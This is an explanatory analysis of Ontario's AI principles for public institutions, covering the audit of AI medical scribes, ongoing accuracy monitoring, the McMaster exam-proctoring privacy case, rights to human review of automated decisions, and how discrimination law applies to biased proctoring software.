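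### How Ontario chose its AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, keeps a list of approved AI scribes that doctors and other health professionals can buy. The arrangement began in April 2025, nine months before the Principles came out, so Supply Ontario could not have followed them, but it shows what the first principle would change. Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, examined the arrangement in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, a special report of 12 May 2026 that also covers civil servants' use of AI.

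Supply Ontario chose the scribes in two stages. First, vendors declared that their products met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Then Supply Ontario scored them. To test accuracy, it sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a patient and a health professional. The vendors ran the recordings through their systems on their own premises and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association, and from Ontario Health, a provincial agency, judged the notes.

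Spence did not test any scribes herself. Her office reviewed the evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval and found that all 20 had made mistakes:

- Nine fabricated content. Some notes included blood tests or a referral to therapy that nobody had mentioned. Evaluators also found the statement "no masses found", though nobody had discussed masses in the recordings.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
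- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

Some accounts give only the lower figure for missing information. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a talk by Spence, puts it at six of 20 vendors (30%), which leaves out the 11 that missed details in only one test.

The mistakes had little effect on the outcome because accuracy was worth few points. A vendor could earn up to 530 points and needed 371 for approval. The accuracy of its notes was worth 20 points, or about 4%. Its presence in Ontario, which included local ownership, partnerships and headquarters, was worth 159 points, or 30%. No criterion had a minimum score.

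A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could therefore still earn 510 of the 530 points, or 96%. A vendor that scored zero for presence in Ontario could earn at most 371 points, which is exactly the pass mark, so it would have needed a perfect score on everything else to pass. The approved vendors averaged 12 of 20 points for accuracy and 136 of 159 for presence in Ontario.

Supply Ontario rejected Spence's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, replying that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave them enough. This is a weak answer on accuracy, because vendors met the mandatory requirements by declaring that they did, which is not objective evidence. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future AI purchases and to consider live demonstrations.

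The test would have met part of the first principle, because clinicians who did not work for the vendors checked the notes it produced. But a vendor could have run each recording several times and sent in the best note, as Spence pointed out. Supply Ontario also had no minimum level of accuracy, so the evidence could not show that a scribe had reached one. And two recordings cannot show how a scribe performs over months of use in a busy clinic.

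### How much two test visits can prove

Even a perfect result would have proved little. Imagine a vendor whose scribe made no errors in either recording. Let *p* be the share of real visits in which the scribe makes an error. The chance of an error-free visit is 1 − *p*, and the chance of two in a row is (1 − *p*)². To find the highest error rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

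(1 − *p*)² = 0.05, so 1 − *p* ≈ 0.224 and *p* ≈ 0.776

A scribe that makes an error in 78% of visits would pass both tests about one time in 20, so two perfect notes would have ruled out only error rates above 78%.

By the same formula, a scribe would need 59 error-free visits in a row to rule out an error rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%. These figures hold only if the test visits are a random sample of the clinic's real visits, which two scripted conversations are not.

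Two visits are equally weak evidence against a particular vendor. If a scribe made an error in one of the two, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The audit shows that these kinds of error were common among the approved products, but not how often any one product makes an error in practice.

A larger test gives a much narrower range. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to check 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits in the summer of 2024. In 19 of the notes (5.3%), the doctors found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. With that many notes, the margin of error runs from roughly 3% to 8%. The doctors had volunteered to try the scribe, so the result may not hold for less enthusiastic users.

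### Errors in testing and errors in the clinic

Stephen Crawford, the minister of public and business service delivery and procurement, objected to the audit's conclusions. He told reporters that the errors arose while the province was reviewing the scribes, and Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* quotes him as saying "that's not actually in operational use with doctors". He also said that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to the broadcaster CJME.

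Crawford is right that the errors arose in testing, and the audit contains no error rates from Ontario clinics. But Supply Ontario approved all 20 vendors, so doctors could buy their products. Finding an error in testing protects patients only if the buyer rejects the product or makes the vendor fix it, and the scoring required neither.

AI scribes elsewhere have made the same kinds of error with real patients. At UC Davis, 18% of the notes left something out and 11.5% contained fabricated information. In October 2026, *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reported that a cardiology clinic's scribe had turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. A doctor would notice that error immediately but could more easily miss a plausible wrong drug name like those in the Ontario tests.

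That makes the doctor's review crucial. OntarioMD advises doctors to check every note, but Spence found the scribes were not required to make doctors confirm they had. She told reporters she had asked her own doctor to look over the transcript, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026).

There is little evidence on how well doctors check the notes. At UC Davis, doctors left unchanged 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied figures. This doesn't prove they were careless, since about two-thirds of the notes they rated had nothing wrong with them. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the software may have flagged trivial ones.

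If a scribe is safe only because a doctor corrects it, the institution should test the two together and count the errors that remain in the signed notes. NIST also recommends that accuracy measures account for how people and AI work together. Neither the Ontario test nor the studies by Taylor and Fox measured the errors left after review, so Crawford's claim that review solves the problem remains unproven.

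Some of the audit's critics went further than Crawford. Will Falk, a Toronto health consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that hallucinations in scribes from 2024 were not news, and that newer scribes were better. He also argued that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes.

Doctors' notes contain mistakes too, so perfection may be the wrong requirement. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, one by a clinician and one by a scribe. The scribe's notes scored higher overall (37.1 against 34.6 out of 40) but slightly lower on accuracy alone (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). A hospital could reasonably require a scribe to be at least as accurate as its doctors. To show that a scribe meets this standard, it would need far more than 18 pairs of notes and would have to test its doctors as well.

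### Why one test is not enough

The IPC and OHRC want institutions to assess a system before deployment and regularly afterwards. Falk's point about newer scribes is a good argument for this. If the products have changed since Supply Ontario tested them, its tests are out of date, whether the products got better or worse.

Vendors can change a product without telling anyone. Many AI tools run on a large model that another company hosts and updates, and *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that these companies do not always publish a list of changes. After an update, the tool can keep running without error messages while its answers become slightly worse. Ordinary monitoring software looks for crashes and delays and will not detect this, so the institution has to keep running the same test cases and compare the results.

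An institution may not know which version it has. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of their three scribes, so they could only record the dates they made the notes. If a hospital tests a scribe in March and the vendor replaces the model in April, the hospital's results are for a model it no longer uses.

A change can also be an improvement. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, compared a scribe's drafts with doctors' edits for 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) reports that the new drafts were shorter and structured differently. Doctors spent less effort reorganizing notes and cutting unnecessary material, and many said the notes had improved. Monitoring methods that adapted to the data detected the change substantially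 faster than fixed ones.

Users change as well. A doctor who reads every line of the notes in the first month may only skim them after a year without a serious mistake. This makes falling edit rates hard to interpret, because doctors edit less both when the notes improve and when they stop paying attention. The San Francisco researchers had the doctors' comments to help them tell which was happening. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and completely unedited notes, and combining these figures with doctors' own ratings. At UC Davis, the average share of words that a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so a hospital would learn more by comparing each doctor's edit rate with her own earlier rate than with her colleagues' rates.

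Regular checks need not take much time. The UC Davis doctors took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form for each note, not counting the time spent reading it. At that speed, 31 doctors could rate 299 notes if each spent about six minutes filling in forms.

The vendor can do some of the testing. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the makers of Hyperscribe, an AI scribe, ran each new version on 823 cases, most from real visits, before releasing it. They produced ten notes per case and had an AI system score them to compare the new version with the last. A family doctor couldn't do this alone, but a large buyer such as Supply Ontario could require it by contract, along with notice of every model change and access to the results. The buyer would still need some tests of its own, since a vendor that always uses the same cases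 may tune its product to them.

The IPC and OHRC do not specify how often "regularly" means. A sensible minimum would be testing after every significant model change and at fixed intervals in between, because users and patients change even if the software stays the same. Supply Ontario's current contracts require scribe vendors to provide a security report every year, but in its published replies to the audit, it made no similar commitment to retest the accuracy of the scribes it had already approved.

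## What the privacy principle requires

A clinic that tests an AI scribe on 299 real visits is using patients' records, so the privacy principle applies to the test as well as to everyday use of the scribe. The clinic needs legal authority to use the records and should use no more of them than the test requires. It should tell patients what it is doing, let them see and correct their information, and keep that information secure. If software makes decisions about people, the principle also gives them a right to involve a human.

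### Privacy by design and legal authority

The IPC and OHRC want institutions to follow "privacy by design", which Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, developed in the 1990s. Under this approach, an institution works out the privacy risks before it builds or buys a system and chooses default settings that protect people without their having to act. A hospital could have its AI scribe delete each recording as soon as the doctor signs the note. If it kept recordings unless a patient objected, most patients would never object, and a patient with severe dementia could not. The two bodies single out people who cannot give informed consent as needing this kind of protection.

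The principle requires institutions to have legal authority to collect personal information. Under FIPPA and its municipal counterpart, they have it only if a statute expressly authorizes the collection, the information is for law enforcement, or the collection is necessary to the proper administration of a lawfully authorized activity. Consent is not one of these grounds, so a university that has no need for a recording cannot make it lawful by having students tick a consent box.

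An institution may put information it has already collected to a new use if the person consents. In health care, by contrast, the patient's consent, which is often implied, is the usual basis for collecting information under PHIPA.

### Using less personal information

Institutions should use only the personal information that the purpose requires. The IPC and OHRC suggest using de-identification and synthetic data to reduce the need for such information.

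De-identification means removing or blurring the details that reveal who someone is, and taking out names is rarely enough. Suppose a university deletes the names from 36,000 student records but leaves each student's date of birth and program. If the birth dates are spread evenly over six years and the students over 50 programs, there are about 2,190 × 50 = 109,500 possible combinations. The chance that nobody else shares a particular student's combination is

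(1 − 1/109,500)^35,999 ≈ 0.72

About 72% of students would therefore be the only person with their combination of date of birth and program, and anyone who knew both could pick out that student's record. If the university kept only the year of birth, there would be 300 combinations with an average of 120 students in each. The data would be much safer and just as useful for most research on grades.

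Synthetic data is artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. A vendor can test software on invented patients without exposing anybody. But the program that generates the data usually has to learn the patterns from real records first, so the institution still needs authority to use those records. The program may also copy an unusual record too closely, and the invented patients may differ from a clinic's actual patients.

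In an endnote, the IPC and OHRC admit that AI strains the ideas on which privacy law rests:

- **Collecting little.** AI systems routinely need large and varied data to work well.
- **Keeping to one purpose.** Institutions and vendors sometimes reuse information to train AI, as the snow-clearing town did with its old requests.
- **Deleting what is no longer needed.** What a system learned in training can remain after the data is gone. If a hospital trains a model on 10,000 scans and then destroys them, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusted) still reflect the scans.
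- **Anonymizing.** AI can sometimes re-identify people. Software could compare the university's nameless records with thousands of social media profiles far faster than a person could.

The two bodies acknowledge this problem but do not resolve it. They attach the endnote to a sentence telling institutions to comply with privacy law, and they do not explain, for example, whether a hospital that has to destroy a scan must also retrain the model trained on it. An institution can most easily avoid the question by keeping its data out of the vendor's training. Kosseim recommended this to McMaster University in a case that tested most of the duties in this principle two years before the IPC and OHRC published it.

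### The exam software at McMaster

In January 2021, a McMaster University student complained to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) about software that monitored students during online exams. The student wanted to remain anonymous, so the IPC closed the complaint and opened its own case. Kosseim published her findings in February 2024 in *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001*.

McMaster had adopted the software in 2020, when the pandemic made ordinary exams impossible. It used two programs from Respondus. One of them, LockDown Browser, stops students from searching the web, opening other files or copying and pasting during an exam. It collects little more than a name and a course code.

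Respondus Monitor takes a picture of the student's photo identification and records video and sound until the exam is over. It tracks facial expression, posture, direction of gaze and speech, and builds a temporary template of the face to check that the same person stays in front of the camera. AI then compares the session with other recordings, including those of students writing the same exam, and flags anything that might be cheating.

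The instructor received a list of the flags and could watch the video only with permission from the university's academic integrity office. McMaster told the IPC that investigators had reviewed recordings in just two cases since 2020. It charged both students with misconduct. It also believed the software deterred others from cheating, which would not show up in that number.

### The necessity test

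The statute that created McMaster allows it to hold exams but does not mention recording students. The university therefore had to show that the collection was necessary, under a test from the Court of Appeal for Ontario's decision in *Cash Converters Canada Inc. v. Oshawa (City)* (2007).

A City of Oshawa by-law had required second-hand stores to record each seller's name, gender, date of birth, address, telephone number and height, check three pieces of identification, and send the records to the police electronically. One store that challenged the by-law had bought more than 28,000 items in 2003, of which police had seized 30, worth about $1,200 in total. The court concluded that a software vendor and the police's wish to get the data without visiting the stores had driven the change. The city said the purpose was to protect consumers, but it had not shown that it needed all this information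 for that purpose, so the court declared the main provisions to be of no effect.

The test has two steps:

1. Is the activity one that the institution may lawfully carry out?
2. Is each item of personal information necessary to administer that activity properly? Information that is merely helpful fails the test. If the institution can achieve its purpose another way, it has to choose the other way.

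The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) applies the second step item by item. The court gave the example of a Toronto housing corporation that asked tenants for two documents before it would issue a parking sticker. The corporation needed proof of ownership to stop tenants from renting their spaces to outsiders, but it did not need proof of insurance. In another case, the IPC ordered the province's liquor board to stop collecting the personal information of people who bought through wine, beer and spirits clubs, except in limited circumstances, and to destroy what it had collected.

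McMaster easily passed the first step. Kosseim found that the power to hold exams includes the power to supervise them, in a hall or online, and that this remained true after the pandemic. At the second step, she accepted that LockDown Browser needed a name and a course code. She also found that everything Respondus Monitor collected was "technically necessary": identification to confirm who was writing the exam, biometric data to detect suspicious behaviour, and recordings so that a person could check the flags. She concluded that the collection was lawful "under current law".

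### Where McMaster broke the law

FIPPA requires an institution to tell people its legal authority for collecting their information, the main purposes, and whom they can ask about it. McMaster had published most of this, but students had to piece it together from several web pages. It had also left out a telephone number, which it added during the investigation. Kosseim found that scattered information was not proper notice for data this sensitive.

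The Principles call for more notice than FIPPA does, saying that people should be told whether an institution is using their information to develop, refine or operate an AI system. Under the Principles, McMaster students would have had to be told about a use of their information that Kosseim considered unlawful.

Respondus's terms allowed it to take random samples of the recordings to improve its product and to share them with researchers under contract. McMaster described this data as anonymized because it came without names, grades or photo identification. Kosseim disagreed, since a video of a student's face identifies the student even without a name. Under FIPPA, an institution can use information for a second purpose without consent only if that purpose is consistent with the first, meaning the person might reasonably have expected it. Students who sit an exam do not expect to help a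 company develop its software, and McMaster had given them no way to agree or refuse.

Respondus also had no technical need for the samples. It had said publicly that it did not use data from the European Union or California in this way, so it could evidently run exams without the samples.

McMaster's contract with Respondus was part of the problem. The university had signed a licence for LockDown Browser but produced no separate agreement for Respondus Monitor, so the company's standard online terms applied. Ontario's rules require security measures that are reasonable for the kind of record, so video of students in their bedrooms needs stronger protection than a list of course codes. The security terms were reasonably good. They provided for encryption, regular testing and prompt notice of a breach, and Kosseim asked for no changes to them. But the contract did not require Respondus to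 warn McMaster if the authorities demanded a student's recording.

### What Kosseim recommended and what McMaster did

Kosseim recommended that McMaster get a written undertaking from Respondus to stop using students' information to improve its product without their consent. If the company did not promptly give one and act on it, she recommended that the university stop using Respondus Monitor until it had negotiated a proper agreement. She also called for clear notice in one place and deletion of the data from the company's servers at least once a year. Deletion would not undo whatever Respondus had learned from earlier samples, which is the retention problem described in the endnote.

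She then went beyond what FIPPA required. Because Ontario had no binding rules on AI, she recommended additional "guardrails":

- an algorithmic impact assessment, which McMaster agreed to carry out;
- consultation with students, particularly those from marginalized groups, and with outside experts;
- the option for any student to write the exam in person instead;
- an informal way to challenge a flag before a misconduct case begins;
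- a check that Respondus had obtained its training data lawfully;
- a ban on training its algorithms on McMaster students' information without their consent;
- continued monitoring for misuse and for bias, such as more frequent flags for students with darker skin.

Most of these reappear in the Principles. Kosseim had no power to order any of them at the time, and in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *AI on campus*, she wrote that depending on the goodwill of public institutions was "simply not adequate".

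By 1 November 2024, McMaster had carried out the IPC's recommendations to its satisfaction, and the IPC closed the file. The university posted a notice about the software on 11 March 2025 and stopped using Respondus Monitor on 1 May. According to McMaster University's *Respondus* page, instructors can still request LockDown Browser. The page gives no reason for dropping Respondus Monitor. There is little basis for crediting the IPC, because McMaster had satisfied it six months earlier and could have kept the software.

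### Whether the tool defined the need

Kosseim's reasoning about Respondus Monitor has a weakness. She asked what the software needed to function, and almost any well-designed program would pass that test. If McMaster had bought software that detected nervousness from students' heart rates, collecting their heart rates would have counted as necessary. An institution could therefore justify collecting more data by choosing a more intrusive tool.

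The Court of Appeal reasoned differently. Oshawa's reporting system also depended on the data the stores had to send, but the court compared the data with the city's purpose of protecting consumers. The equivalent question for McMaster is whether it could have protected the integrity of its exams without biometric monitoring. There were signs that it could. As an accommodation, it had people supervise 34 students over Zoom in 2020–21 and 32 the following year. It also advised instructors to consider take-home exams and projects first. McGill University's *Online proctoring* page goes further and recommends against online proctored exams in general.

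The best reply is that these alternatives could not have replaced the software. Supervising 34 students over Zoom does not show that McMaster could have found enough people to supervise thousands during a pandemic, and a person on Zoom can also see into a student's bedroom. Some professional accreditation bodies may require supervised exams, which would rule out essays. Courts also interpret the powers of public bodies broadly, and a privacy commissioner is poorly placed to tell a university how to examine nurses.

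The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC) does not always accept the collection of personal information just because a tool needs it to work. In *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025), the IPC found that the University of Waterloo's vending machines had collected images of faces unlawfully. The machines' face detection software could not work without the images, but they were not necessary for selling snacks.

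This reply is convincing for 2020 and 2021 but much less so for 2024, when exam halls were open again. Kosseim recommended that every student be able to choose an exam in person. If McMaster could offer that, it probably needed to record only the students who could not get to campus. The university weakened its case by claiming, in response to her draft, that it could prioritize efficiency and commercial viability "irrespective of necessity". Kosseim rejected this claim and said it troubled her, but she still found the collection lawful.

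A proportionality test, which asks whether the benefit is worth the intrusion, would have helped. *The Surveillant University* (Scassa, 2022) had proposed that universities judge remote proctoring by proportionality as well as necessity. McMaster would have had to weigh two misconduct charges and an unknown amount of deterrence against filming every student in the affected courses, often at home.

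Italy's data protection authority accepts online supervision but not the software's use of biometric data, according to Mulassano in *Testing and distance learning*. In September 2021, it fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 for using Respondus, partly because the university had no legal basis for processing biometric data, as EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021) recounts. The authority still objected to biometric processing in January 2026, when it fined an online university €50,000 for checking attendance with biometric data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority found use of biometric data by e-Campus Online University*.

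Other European decisions also depended on which features were in use, according to the review *From data subject to data suspect* (2023). European law gives biometric data special protection that FIPPA does not, so an Ontario regulator could not simply copy the result. But assessing each function separately is close to the item-by-item approach in *Cash Converters*, and it would have let McMaster keep the video while giving up face and eye tracking.

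The IPC and OHRC limit the use of information to what the "intended purpose" requires, but they let the institution describe that purpose. A university that writes "prevent cheating in a nursing exam with 400 students" has to consider different ways of doing so, whereas "automated proctoring" already assumes the method. The *Important Respondus Notice* from Seneca Polytechnic in Toronto is closer to the more specific description. The college still endorses Respondus Monitor, but only for limited purposes, such as a course whose accreditation requires a supervised exam.

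### Seeing and correcting what a system generates

People should be able to see and correct their personal information "where appropriate", including information that an AI system has generated about them. FIPPA already lets people see what an institution holds about them and ask it to correct errors. If the institution refuses, they can have a statement of disagreement attached to the record.

These rights work better for facts than for inferences. For example, a report might state that a student looked away from the screen 14 times and was probably cheating. If the video shows that she looked away only four times, the university should correct the number. But "probably cheating" is more like an opinion, and the IPC has generally not used the right of correction to replace one opinion with another. The student might get only a note in the file that she disagrees.

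At McMaster, Kosseim went further than this, asking the university to give students a chance to explain and, where warranted, to remove the flag and delete any inference or allegation based on it from the student's record. This is a good model for the Principles, because a note of disagreement helps little if the next person to open the file sees the word "cheating" first. It also requires the university to know where each flag has been copied, since deleting it from the proctoring report is not enough if an instructor has included it in an email to the department.

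### The right to a human decision

The IPC and OHRC say that people subject to an automated decision process should have at least a right of review if the risk is not high. If the risk is high and the process can materially affect their well-being, they should be able to opt out and have a human decide instead. They have to opt out before the decision is made, so the institution must tell them about the software early enough for them to choose.

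The two commissions do not define "high risk" or specify whether a process counts as automated if a person makes the final decision.

At McMaster, an instructor decided whether to pursue each flag raised by the exam proctoring software. On a narrow reading, the software made no decision, so students would have neither right. But the software determined which students the instructor looked at, and the two bodies refer to decision "processes", which suggests a broader reading. The risk is arguably high, because a misconduct finding can keep someone out of a profession. An opt-out is practical, since the university can have an invigilator supervise the student in person.

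Suppose a city uses software to decide applications for emergency help with rent. A family wrongly refused could lose its home, so this use is clearly high-risk. But if the software answers in a day and a caseworker takes six weeks, a tenant facing eviction cannot realistically opt out of the automated decision. The Court of Appeal noted a similar problem in Oshawa, where some people sold their belongings to meet daily needs, so it was unclear whether they consented freely. The city would do better to let the software approve claims and send every likely refusal to a caseworker, even if the applicant doesn't ask.

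An emergency department might use software to rank patients by urgency. Few decisions carry a higher risk, but an unconscious patient cannot opt out, and someone with chest pain should not have to read a notice before being assessed. If a patient did opt out, the nurse would still have to place her among patients the software had ranked. Opting out could also leave her worse off if the software would have caught signs of infection that a busy nurse missed. A nurse who checks each ranking and can change it immediately would protect patients better than an opt-out.

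Quebec and the European Union have binding rules on automated decisions. Quebec's are in its privacy act for public bodies, and the EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| | The Principles | Quebec's act | The GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Automated decision processes | Decisions based exclusively on automated processing of personal information | Decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects |
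| What people can demand | A review, or a human decision-maker if the risk is high | Reasons, correction of the information used, and a chance to present their views to an employee who can review the decision | Not to be subject to such a decision, unless a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or they explicitly consent |
| Opting out in advance | Yes, if the risk is high | No | Not needed, unless an exception applies |
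| Force | Non-binding | In force since September 2023 | In force since May 2018 |

Quebec's rule offers less choice than the Principles, but it applies however risky the decision is, so nobody has to define "high risk". Its weakness is that it covers only decisions made "exclusively" by automated means. A Quebec university whose professors looked at each flag from the proctoring software before acting on it would probably fall outside the rule, even if they always agreed with the software. The EU's top court narrowed a similar gap in EU law in December 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same logic, a proctoring flag could be an automated decision if professors hardly ever question it.

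The EU's AI Act also lists uses of AI that it considers high-risk, and the list covers all three examples. It includes software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests, evaluates whether people qualify for public benefits, or triages emergency patients. Most of the duties attached to the list were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. None of these duties gives people a general right to opt out.

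The IPC and OHRC's sentence on opting out has an endnote that refers institutions to their privacy and human rights impact assessments. Each institution would therefore rate the risk itself, and two hospitals could reach different answers about the same triage software. They could avoid this by starting from the EU's list and treating every system on it as high-risk unless they can explain in writing why it is not.

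## What the human rights principle requires

The human rights principle addresses discrimination directly. A right to opt out of automated decisions does not by itself protect anyone from discrimination, because a human decision-maker can discriminate as easily as software can. Most of the principle restates existing law, so its meaning depends on what Canadian courts and tribunals count as discrimination.

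### How Canadian law defines discrimination

A college discriminates directly if it rejects applicants over 50 because of their age or uses software that subtracts points for age. Software more often discriminates through a rule that doesn't mention a protected ground. Section 11 of the Code, reproduced in Caselaw.Ninja's *Constructive Discrimination*, forbids a neutral requirement that excludes, restricts or favours a protected group, unless the requirement is "reasonable and bona fide in the circumstances".

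Lawyers call this adverse impact (or adverse effect) discrimination. The Human Rights Legal Support Centre's *Supreme Court of Canada clarifies the law on adverse effect discrimination* gives the example of a schedule that makes all employees work on Friday evenings, which conflicts with some employees' religious observances.

The rule is based on substantive equality, which looks at how a rule affects people in their actual circumstances. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Fraser v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2020), three women who had retired from the RCMP, the federal police, challenged their pension plan. They had shared jobs while raising children. Members who were suspended or on unpaid leave could buy full-time pension credit for the time they missed, but job-sharers could not. The pension rule treated men and women alike, but most job-sharers were women with children. The majority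 held that it discriminated against women, because "identical or facially neutral treatment may frequently produce serious inequality". The women did not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned similarly in March 2026 about a Quebec rule that excluded refugee claimants from subsidized childcare. The rule did not mention sex, but it discriminated against women, according to the court's *Case in Brief* (2026).

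Those two cases arose under the Charter. For human rights codes, the test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Moore v. British Columbia (Education)* (2012). A person who complains has to show three things:

1. She has a characteristic that the code protects.
2. She experienced an adverse impact in an area the code covers, such as services.
3. The protected characteristic was a factor in that impact.

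The Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario applied the same steps in a 2024 decision quoted in Riverview Legal's *Systemic Discrimination (Meaning)*.

Suppose exam proctoring software flags a student with Tourette syndrome because her tics look like glances at hidden notes. She has a disability, she has to answer a suspicion of cheating, and her tics are the reason for the flag. Her case meets the test even if the software works perfectly for everyone else.

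The university would then have to show that it could not accommodate her without undue hardship, which depends on cost, outside funding, and health and safety. This can be hard to prove. In *Moore*, a school district in British Columbia had closed a centre for children with severe learning disabilities, and Jeffrey Moore, who had severe dyslexia, had to move to a private school. The court rejected the district's defence that a budget crisis had left it no choice, because the district had kept an outdoor school that cost about as much and had never studied what else it could offer children like him. A university that never considered any alternative to its proctoring software would have the same difficulty proving undue hardship.

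### What "uniform use" means

The principle's most puzzling instruction to institutions is to "avoid the uniform use of AI systems with diverse groups", on the grounds that such use may result in adverse impact discrimination. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every AI system in the public sector. Every city serves diverse groups, for example, and no city could run a separate spam filter for each.

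In their letter to the head of the public service, the IPC and OHRC explain that without such provisions, people may "inadvertently equate uniform treatment with substantive equality". This suggests a narrower reading, which also fits the case law. An institution should check how well a tool works for different groups, and change something if it fails one of them, rather than assume the tool is fair because everyone gets the same tool, settings and procedure.

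### An invented example

Deciding what to change is difficult. Suppose a proctoring tool gives each student a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags every score above 70. Groups A and B each have 1,000 honest students and 50 who cheat. The tool wrongly flags 2% of the honest students in group A and 6% in group B, perhaps because it often loses track of darker faces in poor light.

| Flag scores above | Honest students flagged, A | Honest students flagged, B | Cheats caught, A | Cheats caught, B |
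|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 for everyone | 20 | 60 | 40 | 42 |
| 80 for everyone | 8 | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| 70 for A, 85 for B | 20 | 20 | 40 | 27 |

If the university raises the threshold to 80 for everyone, the tool flags 42 fewer honest students but misses 20 more who cheated. Whether this makes the tool fairer depends on how the university measures the gap between the groups. The difference in the number of honest students flagged falls from 40 to 22, but an honest student in group B is now 3.75 times as likely to be flagged as one in group A, up from three times.

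Separate thresholds for the two groups make the wrongful flags equal, but the tool then misses 23 of the 50 cheats in group B, compared with 10 in group A. The tool is worse at telling honest students from cheats in group B, and moving the threshold only changes which mistakes it makes.

Separate thresholds also create a legal problem. If the groups differ by race, a student in group A who scores 75 is flagged, but she would not have been in group B. Her race is a protected characteristic, it was a factor in the decision, and the decision harmed her. The university could not rely on the "reasonable and bona fide" exception, which is for neutral rules.

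The university might instead call the lower standard for group B a special program. Section 14 of the Code allows programs that relieve hardship or help disadvantaged people achieve equal opportunity, and the Ontario Human Rights Commission notes that organizations do not need its permission to start one. One purpose of the section, according to the commission's *Why are special programs protected*, is to prevent challenges from people who do not experience the disadvantage. But section 14 seems a poor fit here because the university's own software causes the disadvantage, and the university could replace it. The university would also have to record every student's race to know which threshold to apply.

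The duty to accommodate is more useful because it responds to a person's needs and does not require a separate rule for each race. The student with Tourette syndrome could write her exam with a human invigilator. The university can also address a fault that affects a whole group without treating anyone differently by race. It should first try to fix or replace the tool, or turn off the feature that causes the errors. If that fails, it can offer every student an in-person exam, as Kosseim recommended at McMaster.

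### Why some fairness measures conflict

Even a tool with identical error rates for every group can look unfair by another measure. Suppose a second invented tool catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest students, whatever their age. In a course where 10% of younger students cheat but only 2% of older ones do, the results for every 1,000 students in each group would be:

| | Younger | Older |
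|---|---|---|
| Students who cheat | 100 | 20 |
| Cheats caught | 80 | 16 |
| Honest students flagged | 18 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 45% |

A professor should therefore doubt a flag on an older student much more than one on a younger student. The university could require flags to be equally likely to be correct for both groups, but it would then have to cut the rate of wrongful flags among older students to about 0.4%, and honest younger students would be more than five times as likely to be flagged as honest older ones.

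This follows from the definitions. Let *p* be the share of students who cheat, *T* the share of cheats the tool catches, *F* the share of honest students it flags, and *V* the share of flags that are correct. Then

*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *T*

If *p* differs between two groups, *T* and *V* can both be equal across them only if *F* differs. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a tool that never flags an honest student. Chouldechova derived this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) while studying software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

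An institution therefore has to choose a measure, and the best choice depends on which mistake does more harm. An honest student who is wrongly flagged can face a misconduct case, so a university should mainly compare *F*. Software that ranks emergency patients does more harm when it misses someone who is seriously ill, so a hospital should mainly compare *T*.

Canada also has no fixed threshold at which a gap becomes discrimination. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that compares selection rates and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. In the first example, 98% of honest students in group A and 94% in group B avoid a flag, a ratio of 96%. The gap would pass that test, even though the tool wrongly flags honest students in group B at three times the rate of those in group A. Canadian courts look for a statistically significant pattern and consider it together with the group's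 circumstances.

### Research on proctoring software

The best-known study of bias in real proctoring software, *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022), examined 357 students in four university courses. It used image analysis to classify each student's skin tone and compared the results with the software's output. The software was significantly more likely to flag students with darker skin for review, and it flagged women with the darkest skin far more often than any other group. This shows why checking for race and sex separately is not enough. The study covered only four courses and vendors have since updated the software, so it can't show how today's products perform.

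A later case in the Netherlands shows how hard it is to prove discrimination against one person. A Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam complained that proctoring software had trouble detecting her face unless she shone a light on it. In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination and required the university to disprove it. After the university produced data on its exam sessions, the institute concluded in October 2023 that the software had not been shown to disadvantage her because of her race, but it criticized how the university had handled her complaint. An Ontario university without such data would have little evidence to rebut a similar complaint.

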